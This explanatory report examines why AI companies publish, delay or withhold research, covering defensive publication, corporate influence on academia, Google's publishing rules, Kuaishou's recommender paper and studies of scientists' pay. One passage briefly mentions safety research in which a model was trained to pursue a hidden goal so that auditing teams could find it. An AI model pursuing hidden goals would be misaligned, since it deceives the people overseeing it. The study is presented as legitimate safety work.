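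OpenAI's stated aim was "to push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics." It also stood to gain customers for the next model, applicants who want to work on it, and a stronger claim to lead the field. Consistent with the scientific aim, OpenAI kept earlier versions public, released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and promised to fund workshops on results produced by AI. But a week earlier, a group of mathematicians advising on AI, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had asked AI companies to stop testing hard problems on private models. They feared a two-tier system in which the companies would get ahead of everyone else. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice, yet it published hundreds of results from a private model.

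### Blocking a patent with a paper

Some papers are defensive publications, meant to stop anyone else from patenting an idea. Suppose a company finds a way to shrink a language model so that it runs on a phone. It wants to keep using the method but doesn't think a patent is worth the legal fees, or doubts that it could get one. In the United States, many software patents became harder to obtain after the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*. Defensive publication then works like this:

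1. The company publishes a description that is detailed enough for another engineer to carry out the method. A vague announcement gives much weaker protection.
2. The website, journal or conference records the date on which the public could first read it. The paper is now "prior art," the term for what the public already knew.
3. A competitor later applies for a patent on the same method.
4. The patent examiner searches earlier publications, finds the paper and rejects the claims it covers. The examiner can also reject a small variation that would have been obvious to a specialist who had read the paper.
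5. If the examiner misses the paper and grants the patent, the company can use the paper to challenge it, either at the patent office or in court.

IBM published a journal, the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, from 1958 to 1998 to prevent others from patenting the inventions it described. A conference paper has the same effect if it contains enough detail, whatever the reason for publishing it.

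A defensive paper blocks patents only on what it describes or makes obvious, so a competitor can still patent a real improvement, and the company may then need a licence to use it. A competitor who applied before the paper came out can also still get a patent. By publishing, the company usually gives up its own chance to patent the work. Companies rarely announce which papers are defensive, so nobody knows how much AI research they publish for this reason.

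### Research as influence

Critics argue that if companies employ or fund many of the experts who advise AI regulators, they can influence that advice without faking any results. In this view, companies can fund research on some questions and ignore others, and make work harder for researchers whose conclusions would hurt the business.

Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla made this argument in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). The title refers to Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco industry recruited scientists to cast doubt on the dangers of second-hand smoke. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that large technology companies fund universities for similar ends, which include looking socially responsible, influencing university events and decisions, affecting which questions scientists study, and finding sympathetic academics. In the computer science departments of four leading North American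 universities, they found that more than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

Their evidence shows how common the ties are, but not that funded professors reach more favorable conclusions than others. The comparison with tobacco is also weak in one respect, because cigarette companies paid scientists to cast doubt on a harm the companies knew about, while much of the university research that technology companies fund has nothing to do with whether their products are dangerous. Still, a professor who expects to apply for another grant may avoid a subject without being told to.

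Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru in 2020 is more direct evidence, because it concerned a company paper. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team. She and colleagues at Google and the University of Washington wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned about the environmental impact of large language models, the biases they absorb from training data and their ability to produce fluent text without understanding it. Google was building such models for its own products. After Gebru and her colleagues submitted the paper to a conference, managers told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

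Gebru set conditions for staying at Google, including an account of who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. Google told her that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Google's Jeff Dean told staff that the authors had missed the two-week review period and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google had not enforced the two-week rule evenly.

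Dean's scientific objections may have had some merit, but conference reviewers could have raised them, and Google could have published a reply. Reuters reported later that month that Google had begun extra reviews of papers on sensitive topics, and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one paper. Staff at Google DeepMind have since described a similar reluctance there to release unflattering papers. The conference published *Stochastic Parrots* in March 2021 and suspended Google's sponsorship that year. Google's attempt to keep its name off the paper brought *Stochastic Parrots* far more readers than it would otherwise have had, and gave them a reason to doubt Google's other papers on AI ethics.

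Selective publication is hard for a reader to detect. If a company runs ten honest studies of its model, five of which reveal a serious fault, and publishes only the other five, anyone who checks the papers will find nothing wrong with them, but together they will give a false picture of the model. The risk of exposure discourages a company from faking results but does little to stop it from withholding them.

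### Safety research as reputation

Papers on AI safety raise the same suspicion, because they make a company look responsible when many people fear its products. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by subject and asked what each company stood to gain.

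They considered three incentives for companies to do safety research. A reputation for safety probably helps a company attract customers and staff, and protects it somewhat if something goes wrong. Safety research can help it comply with regulations, such as a requirement to explain AI decisions. Some safety research improves the product. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, and it also made chatbots more helpful.

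Papers on improving human feedback made up 39% of the total, and another 24% were on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Only one paper studied a model deliberately built to misbehave, and none covered the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another or ways to limit the harm from a model its developers don't trust. The large share of papers on human feedback fits the idea that companies favour safety work that also improves their products.

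However, the count covers only published work, and Delaney and colleagues note that companies may have good reasons to keep some safety research private, such as when it would help attackers. Their analysis also leaves out the values of employees and leaders, although all three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale risks from AI. Their forecast that companies would have little incentive to study deliberately misaligned models has not held up well. Anthropic has since published several such studies, including one in 2025 in which it trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of researchers to find it.

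A company's motive for publishing a paper also doesn't determine whether the paper is right. Training with human feedback did make chatbots less offensive, although it also made them easier to sell, and a correct proof from OpenAI is as useful to a mathematician as one from a university. Motive matters more when readers have to rely on the company's own choice of tests or data, as they do with many papers about the safety of its products. Unfavorable findings then deserve more trust than favorable ones, since the company had less reason to publish them.

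## The view that publishing helps rivals more than the company

A company's competitors are often the best equipped to use its papers, because they already have the staff and computers to try the ideas. A paper also spares them from repeating the attempts that failed. Many managers now think the harm of helping competitors outweighs the benefits of publishing. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company in early 2024 whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy.

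People who hold this view argue that a company's most valuable results are usually the most valuable to its competitors too, though few of them think every paper does harm. If a company can impress recruits and customers with its less valuable results, it has little reason to publish the others.

### The transformer and ChatGPT

Google's transformer paper is the main example. Most earlier language models processed a sentence one word at a time, so each step had to wait for the previous one. The transformer uses a technique called attention to compare all the words in a passage with one another at once, so engineers could split the work among many chips and train much larger models in the same time. The researchers trained their best English-to-French translation system in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, which many outside labs could afford, and released their code.

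OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018, a year after Google's "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google obtained a US patent on the transformer in 2019, but OpenAI continued to build on it. In an interview released in February 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the paper, that tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars of other companies' market value was based on it.

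In 2022, DeepMind published a result that competitors could apply to their next training run without inventing anything. It showed that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla model had a quarter as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla performed better for about the same training cost because DeepMind had trained it on more than four times as much text.

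Sara Hooker, then at Cohere, told Hemmadi in 2024 that private models that handle images and sound as well as text were far ahead of open ones, while the gap was smaller for text-only models. The text-only models had developed while company labs still published freely, and the others appeared after the labs began sharing less. Hooker meant this as a complaint about secrecy, but her comparison also supports the view that publishing helps rivals more. Other differences, such as the cost of collecting images and video, may explain some of the gap.

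### Google changes its rules

In February 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Dean told Google's research staff that OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, and that Google would now share papers only after turning the work into products. The *Washington Post* reported this in May, citing people with knowledge of the meeting. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* described the rule slightly differently, saying that Google would publish once it had had a chance to use the findings in its products.

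The reported rule delayed papers but did not ban them, though some later accounts describe this as the point when Google stopped publishing AI research. Google also kept publishing research with no obvious use in a product, so its managers cannot have applied the rule to everything.

Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, two months after Dean's announcement. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the combined lab, Google DeepMind, had made publishing harder by imposing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and requiring several people to approve a paper. The report cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), another summary of the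 report, adds that three former scientists described a reluctance to release studies that could help competitors or make Gemini look weak beside models such as OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepMind said it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

The argument that publishing helps rivals justifies only some of this withholding. If DeepMind withholds a better training method, competitors lose something they could have used, but withholding a test on which Gemini did badly mainly keeps customers from finding out, since OpenAI can run the same test on Gemini. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the lab had also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Publishing that work might have helped OpenAI fix them, or provoked it to publish weaknesses in Google's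 models.

A few weeks before the *Financial Times* described the change, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote in *Career Update* (2025) that he was leaving DeepMind after seven years because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He said he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. Carlini believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, because no single organisation can work out how to make AI secure. He gave no details of the papers involved and was explaining his own resignation, but his account agrees with what the other scientists told the newspaper.

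### No release, delayed release and selective release

Dean told Patel that Google might not publish something it considers critical. He said it puts other techniques into products first, then decides whether to publish them in full or only in outline, and publishes much of the rest openly. A company can therefore restrict publishing by withholding a result, delaying it or leaving out details.

A company that never releases a result protects the idea until someone else finds it or someone who knows it leaves. Complete secrecy also rules out a patent, because patent offices normally publish applications after 18 months. A competitor who later makes the same discovery may patent it.

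Delaying publication protects the company's head start. Google's camera team developed a way to take photographs in very low light and put it into Pixel phones before publishing a research paper on the system. Competitors could read how it worked only after customers could buy it, and the researchers still got to publish. In a fast-moving field, however, researchers can lose the credit for being first during a six-month embargo.

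A company that publishes selectively permanently protects the work that earns it money and publishes in areas where it loses little. Hemmadi reports that ServiceNow is less likely to publish about technology it is currently building into products. When it does, it sometimes applies for intellectual property protection first, and it replaces its own datasets with public ones, so readers can learn the method but cannot reproduce the product.

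### What the main labs publish in late 2026

The largest American labs now mostly release work selectively and keep secret how they build their best models. They rarely publish their internal rules, so outsiders have to infer them from what the labs release and what their staff report.

Google DeepMind keeps the details of Gemini private but still publishes a great deal. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counted papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Google and Microsoft had the highest counts of any organisation, including universities. Google also releases some models for anyone to download. It built the latest, Gemma 4, with the same research and training infrastructure as Gemini 3, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*.

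OpenAI became more secretive in March 2023, when it left GPT-4's size, training data and training method out of its technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away. He said that competition was, for the time being, a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety.

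OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release shows how much a company can publish under such a policy. A competitor can read all 722 manuscripts without learning how OpenAI trained the model that wrote them. The release may have hurt mathematicians more than it helped rival labs. IBTimes UK's *Fields Medallist Says OpenAI's 700 AI-Generated Maths Papers Have 'Annihilated' His Research* (2026) reported that Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won one of the highest honours in mathematics, feared the release would discourage young scholars.

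**Anthropic** told Albergotti in 2024 that it would publish all its safety research but withhold findings about making models more capable, for competitive reasons. A year later, Carlini, who had joined Anthropic from DeepMind, said that as he understood it, the company doesn't publish its work on training the best models and designing products because it doesn't count that work as research. He said it publishes safety work because every developer needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. He admitted that he had received some special treatment and did not know whether another recruit would get the same assurances. Safety research is hard to separate from capability research, because a safety technique can also improve a product, as training with human feedback did.

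In early 2024, Albergotti described Meta as the lone outlier among the leading labs because it published its research and let almost anyone use its Llama models. It ranked fourth in the foundation-model count, behind Google, Microsoft and Tsinghua University. But Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source, so its earlier openness is a poor guide to what it will release next.

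Chinese companies publish heavily. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of papers at leading AI conferences, lists 544 from Alibaba and 203 from Tencent, compared with 98 from Meta and 57 from Google. Google ranks seventh among companies in this count but first in the other, because the two studies cover different sets of papers. Neither count shows whether a paper contains anything a competitor would want. DeepSeek's openness is better documented, but the company gives away less than it seems to if its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is right that competitors would struggle to run its models as cheaply even with full instructions.

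*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) examined papers reporting experiments at five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024 and found that the share with at least one company author fell notably after a peak between 2018 and 2021. That peak came before ChatGPT, so the race that followed its release cannot have started the decline. The study suggests that the remaining company papers may be essentially academic research by people with academic backgrounds, as one would expect if managers were holding back the commercially useful work.

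However, companies may simply be publishing elsewhere. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) also found a decline in industry-funded papers after 2020 and attributed it partly to a move from conferences to cheaper and faster outlets. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that the number of AI preprints written only by companies rose about 36% relative to 2024. Both trends fit what Daniel Zhang of Stanford University told Albergotti, that big technology companies still published many AI papers but were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

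### Did Google publish too early or build too late?

Google had more than five years between the transformer paper and ChatGPT. It added BERT, a transformer-based language model, to its search engine in 2019, and by 2020 it had an internal chatbot called Meena. Dean told Patel that many employees enjoyed chatting with Meena over lunch during the pandemic. But Google did not offer the public a chatbot until 2023.

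Dean's explanation is that Google judged chatbots as it would a search engine. They often got facts wrong and sometimes said offensive things, and Google did not quite appreciate how useful they would be for tasks nobody would give a search engine, such as drafting a note to a vet. Dean answered "Maybe" to his own question of whether Google would like to have released its chatbot earlier.

In a December 2025 talk at Stanford, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said the company "for sure messed up" by underinvesting when it published the transformer paper (Stanford eCorner, *Google Origins and AI Futures*, 2025). According to Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*, he added that Google had been too scared to bring chatbots to people, and that OpenAI "ran with it." Brin did not express regret about publishing in the quoted remarks.

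Illia Polosukhin, a co-author of the transformer paper, blamed Google's size. He told Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that Google doesn't move unless an idea is "a billion-dollar business" (republished in Advisor Perspectives, 2023). Former employees also said several layers of management had to sign off on ideas. OpenAI had about 375 staff in 2023, including about 150 AI researchers, so it could decide much faster.

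If Google's later six-month embargo had applied in 2017, "Attention Is All You Need" would have come out in December instead of June, leaving OpenAI almost five years to build ChatGPT. Under the 2023 rule, Google might have held the paper until it put BERT into search, which would have delayed OpenAI by a little over two years. Even that assumes nobody else would have found a similar design, though researchers in Montreal had published the attention technique in 2014 and many groups were working on it.

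Shazeer suggested to Patel that publishing the transformer may have helped Google, because the company probably needed to see others use the idea to understand its value. He also thinks AI will create so much new wealth that one company's gain need not be another's loss. But Google was doing well again when he said this, and learning a product's value from a competitor is expensive.

### MapReduce and Hadoop

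Google had given away a valuable idea before. In 2004 Dean and his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat published a paper on MapReduce, Google's system for processing huge amounts of data on thousands of ordinary computers. Suppose an engineer wants to count how often each word appears on a billion web pages:

1. MapReduce splits the pages among the computers, and each one lists the words on its share.
2. The system sorts the lists so that all entries for the same word go to the same computer.
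3. That computer adds up the entries and reports the total.
4. If a computer breaks down along the way, the system gives its work to another.

"MapReduce: Simplified Data Processing on Large Clusters" (2004) described Google's system for processing data across many computers. To count words, for example, an engineer has to write only the short programs for listing and adding. Google had published a paper on its file storage system a year earlier, so outsiders now had the outline of both systems. Doug Cutting and Mike Cafarella, who were building a free search engine, wrote their own versions, which became the free software Hadoop. Yahoo, then one of Google's main search competitors, hired Cutting in 2006, and by 2008 Hadoop helped build its search index.

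Publishing MapReduce therefore helped a direct competitor, but Yahoo did not catch up, and in 2009 it agreed to let Microsoft's search engine supply its results. Google probably lost more in renting out data-processing software, a business it had not yet entered. Amazon began renting out Hadoop as a service in 2009, and Google launched its own equivalent only in 2015. By then many companies had written their data software for Hadoop, so Google had to sell them a service that ran Hadoop, which other people had built from Google's idea.

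Google also gained from publishing. From 2007, it worked with IBM to teach university students this style of computing, using Hadoop, so graduates could arrive already knowing how to work the way Google did. One case can't show whether the gain exceeded the loss, so economists study the question by estimating spillovers across many firms.

The 2023 rule, which makes researchers wait until their work is in a product before publishing it, would not have prevented any of this. Google had been using MapReduce for more than a year before the paper appeared, and the work was already in its products. The rule protects the product researchers have in mind but does little to protect businesses the company might enter later.

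### Ideas leave with people

Secrecy protects an idea only while the people who know it stay. All eight people who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by the end of 2023. One of them, Aidan Gomez, co-founded Cohere. Another, Shazeer, left in 2021 to start the chatbot company Character.AI. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Shazeer and part of his team, but in June 2026 he announced that he was leaving for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Dean and Ghemawat had left Google too, along with others.

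A confidentiality agreement can forbid a researcher to take documents or describe a secret project, but she will still remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge may save her next employer months of work. In California, where several leading labs are based, courts also refuse to enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

Still, a departing researcher usually takes what she knows to one company and has to persuade new colleagues to act on it, whereas a paper gives every competitor the written method on the same day. Secrecy is therefore still useful, even though staff turnover shortens the time a method stays secret.

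### What a few months are worth

The best reply to the transformer example is that competition among AI companies has changed. In 2017 nobody was earning much from language models, so a six-month head start had little commercial value. Today, companies sell them to huge numbers of customers, who can switch when a better or cheaper model appears.

Suppose a company spends $500 million a month running its models and finds a way to cut that by a tenth. It has a $50 million cost advantage for each month that competitors lack the method, so delaying publication by six months could be worth $300 million. If the company had spent only $100,000 a month, as a small service might have in 2017, the same delay would have been worth $60,000.

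The calculation assumes that competitors would not find the method on their own. If one of them finds it after two months, the embargo protects very little for the remaining four months. Large labs often work on the same problems at the same time, so this must happen fairly often, but their secrecy makes it impossible to count the cases.

The argument that publishing helps rivals more than the company is strongest for results like Chinchilla's, which a competitor can use in its next training run. It is much weaker for an idea like the transformer, whose value took years of further work to appear. Managers have to judge which kind of result a paper contains before anyone knows. Google did not recognise how valuable the transformer would be in 2017, even though it had some of the best researchers in the field.

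## What companies reveal and withhold about systems in use

When a company publishes a paper about a system it already uses, it usually knows what the system is worth because it has measured what the system adds. It may not know the worth of a new idea, as Google didn't with the transformer. Papers about systems in use are therefore the best test of whether a company can publish without giving away its advantage. Most companies that write them describe the method but withhold the customer data, the code and the amount of money involved.

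### What conferences accept as proof

Several conferences review applied-system papers separately from other research. KDD, a leading data-science conference, has an applied data science track and a research track, and its *Research Track* call for 2026 lets authors submit a paper to only one of the two. The main language-processing conferences have industry tracks. *ACL 2026 Industry Track* (Li, Rehm and Tu, 2026) reports that ACL's track received 532 submissions, almost all about large language models, and accepted 153. Innovative Applications of AI (IAAI), a conference devoted entirely to systems in practical use, will meet for the 39th time in February 2027.

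KDD (2018) asked authors to prove that a system was in use by measuring how it performed after launch, and other conferences now ask for similar evidence. CIKM, a conference on information and knowledge management, has one of the strictest rules. Under its 2026 call, *Applied Research Papers*, the organisers reject a paper unread if it has no figures on performance and usage after launch, although they leave some room for systems with a clear path to deployment. A firm can't have those figures until competitors can see the product, so the rule usually delays publication until after launch. The Web Conference's *Call for Industry Tracks* requires authors to state how they deployed or released their work, and for how long.

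AAAI (2026), the association that runs the IAAI conference, counts a system as deployed for the conference's deployed track once it is in production, end-users are using it and the authors have collected meaningful data on its performance. It recommends including co-authors from the organisation that uses the system. The *Call for Industry Track Submissions* from MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, also accepts systems that a firm is still planning or has cancelled, but requires the first author and most of the others to work in industry.

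Reviewers for IAAI's deployed track prefer papers that report failures and abandoned approaches over "success-only narratives." Competitors could use these reports to avoid the same failures. Authors can satisfy the reviewers by reporting failures that no longer matter much. They can also report benefits as percentages, which reveal little about what the system earns.

### A video recommender at Kuaishou

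In February 2025, Jiaxin Deng and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, posted a preprint called *OneRec*. It describes software that chooses which videos people see next. Most such software works in stages: a fast, crude model picks some candidates from millions of videos, then slower models score them and put them in order. Kuaishou replaced these stages with a single model, which works like this:

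1. Software turns each video into a short code, giving similar videos similar codes.
2. The model reads the codes of videos that a user has watched and writes the codes for the next batch, much as a language model writes words. It produces a whole batch of five to ten videos, so that they go well together.
3. A second model, trained on users' past behaviour, scores several possible batches. Kuaishou needs it because the app shows only one batch for each request, so the company never sees how the user would have reacted to the others.
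4. Kuaishou trains the first model to favour batches that the second model scored highly.

The company then tested the new system live on some users while others kept the old one. Watch time rose by 1.6%, which is a large gain because engineers had already spent years improving the old system.

| | What Kuaishou disclosed | What it withheld | What a competitor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The model's structure and the training steps | Code and some settings, such as how long people must watch a batch for it to count as good | Build its own version and tune it |
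| Data | The kinds of behaviour it used, such as watching, liking and sharing | Users' viewing histories | Train on its own users' histories, if it has enough |
| Result | A 1.6% rise in watch time | Total watch time and any change in revenue | Learn that the approach works, but not what it would earn |

Readers can fill in part of the last row themselves. Kuaishou, a listed company, tells investors that about 400 million people use its app each day, for a little over two hours on average. If the gain applied to all of that time, it would be about two minutes per person per day. Converting those minutes into money is much harder, because the new system may have changed which advertisements people saw.

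Perhaps the most useful thing Kuaishou revealed was that a single model could beat a mature system with several stages. An engineer at another video company might have struggled to get a budget to try that. After February 2025, she could cite Kuaishou's result to make her case, even without its code.

Large competitors can do more with the paper than small ones. A start-up could copy the design but would have too few viewing histories to train it well. ByteDance, which owns Kuaishou's larger competitor Douyin, has plenty. So withholding the data protects Kuaishou much better from small companies than from ByteDance, its most serious competitor.

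In December 2025 Kuaishou released code and data for OpenOneRec, a related set of models. The data came from 160,000 users, or about one in 2,500 of those who open the app each day. That sample is large enough for researchers to test ideas but too small for anyone to run a competing service with it.

### Publishing the method and keeping the data

Philipp Hartmann and Joachim Henkel offered a general explanation for this kind of openness in *The Rise of Corporate Science in AI* (2020). According to Jee and Sohn's summary of it in *A firm’s creation of proprietary knowledge linked to the knowledge spilled over* (2023), firms do and publish AI research because they hold the data, and so gain most when the field advances.

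If a new way of ranking products raises online sales by 1%, a retailer with sales of $10 billion gains $100 million in sales. A shop with sales of $10 million gains at most $100,000, and may gain nothing if it has too few sales records to train the method. If university researchers read the paper and raise the improvement to 1.5%, the large retailer gains another $50 million in sales without paying for the research. Publishing the method does the retailer little harm as long as nobody else can get its records.

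The argument is weaker when a competitor has equally good data, as ByteDance probably does, or when the data are not exclusive. Developers of large language models train them largely on text from the web, which their competitors can collect too, so their advantage depends more on method. That may be one reason they now guard their training methods more closely than video and shopping companies guard their recommendation systems.

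Jee and Sohn add that a firm needs both data and the know-how to adapt a general algorithm to its own product. It can keep that know-how secret or patent it. Their example is IBM, which published a great deal of AI research and held many AI patents but did not disclose the key knowledge behind its Watson platform.

### Who patents what follows

Jee and Sohn also tested whether a firm gets anything back from the ideas it publishes. They took 5,835 papers that 86 listed companies had published in leading AI journals and conferences between 2006 and 2016, found the later papers in those outlets that cited each one, and counted the patent applications that cited any of those later papers. For example, if a university team improves a method that Microsoft published, Microsoft benefits if it files a patent application citing the university's paper, while an outsider benefits if Amazon files one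 instead.

Outsiders filed about 5,500 of these applications, and the publishing firms filed 146. The comparison is uneven because the outsiders are every other applicant in the world. Even so, a firm should not expect to own much of the work that builds on its papers.

The publishing firm benefited more than outsiders, in relative terms, as follow-up research grew. Jee and Sohn used a Cox regression, a statistical model of how often an event occurs over time. They estimated that ten more follow-up papers were associated with a 26% higher rate of patent filing by the publishing firm and a 7% higher rate by outsiders. But outsiders filed far more applications overall, so a 7% increase in their total is roughly 390 more applications, while a 26% increase for the publishing firms is fewer than 40.

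The publishing firm's rate also rose more than outsiders' when the follow-up papers stayed close to the original subject, but not when more of those papers came from companies. Jee and Sohn therefore advise a firm to consider, before publishing, who is likely to take up the work. University researchers with similar interests are the best audience. If most readers work for other companies, the firm benefits only if it has something they lack, such as better data.

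These are correlations, and the first may be inflated because Jee and Sohn define follow-up research as any later paper that cites the original. That would include the firm's own papers, which its patents naturally cite. About 19% of the patent citations were to papers that called the novelty of the invention into question, so some company papers may have worked as defensive publications. The study counts patents rather than profits, so it cannot show whether publishing was profitable.

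### Why firms and engineers write these papers

One benefit specific to applied-system papers is credit for the engineers. An engineer who has improved a live product usually can't show a future employer the code or the internal sales figures, but she can show a paper with her name on it. Conferences have made such papers easier to write. MLSys does not require industry papers to contain a new method, so engineers don't have to compete with professors on novelty. AAAI gives an award to every paper it accepts for IAAI's deployed track, and for 2027 it has added reports of two to four pages in which practitioners describe their own experience.

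Authors rarely explain in print why they published. Malay Haldar and colleagues at the home-rental company Airbnb did so in *Applying Deep Learning to Airbnb Search* (2018). They hoped an account of their struggles would help other teams starting on similar work, and wrote that they were not trying to advance the frontier of modelling. They described several failures, including an attempt to have the model learn about each home individually, which did not work because even the most popular home can take at most 365 bookings a year, too few to learn from. Their motive may well have been generous, but an account like this also makes a team look competent and honest to potential recruits.

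A company that sells AI software can also use a paper to show buyers that its system works outside the laboratory, and the paper is more convincing if a customer is a co-author. Some firms publish a large round number for the same reason. Carlos Gomez-Uribe and Neil Hunt of Netflix wrote in 2015 that they thought personalisation and recommendations saved the company more than $1 billion a year. The figure impresses readers but doesn't show competitors how to achieve the same saving. However, a strong publication record does not guarantee a good product. IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and software in 2022, after years of disappointing results.

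Recruits learn from these papers what the job would be like. A researcher who wants millions of people to use her work can find out which companies let researchers change a live product, and how quickly they can change it. Jee and Sohn note that companies also sponsor top conferences to advertise their research interests to talented researchers, and cite evidence that firms that invest more in computer science research tend to sponsor and publish more.

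### What outsiders can't check

Because nobody outside Kuaishou can repeat its live test, other researchers can't tell which part of the system produced the gain. Independent checks often change the conclusions even when the original researchers were honest. In 2019, Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 recommendation methods from leading conferences. They could reproduce seven with reasonable effort, and simple older methods often beat six of those. The original comparisons had favored the new methods partly because the researchers tuned the older ones less carefully than their own.

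A live test partly avoids that problem, because the firm compares the new system with one it already depends on. But firms run many tests and publish few. Suppose a company tests 100 useless changes and accepts any gain that chance would produce only 2.5% of the time. Two or three will look like successes, and if the company writes up only those, readers will not learn about the rest. Chance probably doesn't explain a 1.6% gain on an app as large as Kuaishou's, but gains of 0.1% deserve more caution.

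Firms reply that releasing the data would expose their customers. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings from some 480,000 customers, without names, for a public competition to improve its recommendations. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov of the University of Texas identified some of the customers by comparing the ratings with signed reviews on the film website IMDb. Netflix cancelled a second competition in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit. Privacy concerns don't apply to code or revenue, which firms withhold mainly for commercial reasons.

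Most conference organisers accept that firms will keep data private. EACL, the European language-processing conference, tells authors in its 2027 call that they need not release proprietary data. ACL's 2026 Industry Track call asks for reproducible methods and results "though the data may be proprietary." CIKM is stricter and rejects applications that are neither open source nor described fully enough to reproduce. *OneRec* might not have met that requirement, since it was published without code and left out some settings.

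ECML PKDD, a European machine-learning conference, asks authors in its applied track to describe their data, including its size and quality, and the improvement they achieved. The data description helps outsiders judge whether the method might suit their own data, but they still have to trust the firm about the gain among its users, which is usually the main reason to read the paper.

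## Does publishing help companies hire and keep researchers?

Most of the people who said in 2015 that Apple was losing recruits because of its secrecy had never seen its hiring records. Economists have better evidence, from studies of salary offers, surveys of students, job advertisements and conference decisions. Some of it concerns whether researchers prefer employers that let them publish, and the rest concerns whether employers prefer researchers who have published. These are separate questions, because a company can hire someone for her papers and then forbid her to publish any more.

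### What biologists gave up in pay

The best-known estimate of the publishing discount comes from Stern (1999), *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, the study of job offers to young biologists that Rotolo and colleagues cite. In 1998 and 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, many of them finishing postdocs. They described each offer they had received, including the salary and whether the employer would let them publish. Of the 107 who replied, 66 had at least two research job offers, and Stern based the analysis on their 166 offers.

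Stern needed people with several job offers to compare each person's offers with one another, because comparing different people's salaries would mislead. Suppose Ana, a strong candidate, can earn $70,000 at a firm that allows publishing or $84,000 at one that forbids it, while Ben, a weaker candidate, can earn $50,000 or $60,000. Each would earn 20% more by giving up publishing. But if Ana takes the job that allows publishing and Ben takes the one that doesn't, a salary survey would record $70,000 for the researcher who can publish and $60,000 for the one who can't, so publishing would seem to raise pay.

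Jobs that allowed publishing paid about 25% less than other jobs offered to the same person, although comparing salaries across different people showed almost no difference. Stern also describes this as a 25% premium for jobs that bar publishing, but the two figures aren't equivalent. The underlying estimate implies that a biologist who could earn $80,000 in a job that bars publishing would earn about $61,000 in one that allows it. That is a 24% discount from the higher salary or a 31% premium over the lower one.

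If publishing gives a firm earlier access to outside discoveries, its researchers become more productive, and the firm may share some of the gain through higher pay. Stern's estimate is the pay gap that remains after any such increase, so the biologists may have valued publishing at more than 25% of their pay.

Other results from the survey are consistent with this. Among jobs outside universities, employers that rewarded publication most strongly offered about 20% less than those that rewarded it least. Stern also asked the biologists to rank their offers on several qualities, and only 16 of the 53 who did so ranked the best-paid job highest for freedom to choose projects.

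However, the 25% figure depends on very few jobs. The salary analysis covered 123 offers, and over 90% of offers allowed publishing, so at most about a dozen barred it. The discount also shrank and became only marginally significant when Stern excluded university jobs. Firms that forbid publishing may also differ in other ways, such as expecting longer hours, in which case they would have to pay more even if they allowed it.

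The abstract of the published version, Stern (2004), reports a negative relationship between pay and "science", Stern's term for freedom to pursue and publish one's own research. It gives no percentage, so the 25% figure comes from the 1999 working paper. The abstract confirms that the result holds for jobs outside universities and depends on comparing offers to the same person. *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015), a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists 164 offers in the published version and describes two further checks. Biologists with one offer looked similar to those with several, and accepted offers were comparable with rejected ones.

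### Who would give up publishing for nothing

The average pay cut that researchers accept to be able to publish can hide large differences between them. For *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering doctoral candidates who were about to look for work, asking them to choose among hypothetical jobs, some that allowed publishing and others that paid more but did not.

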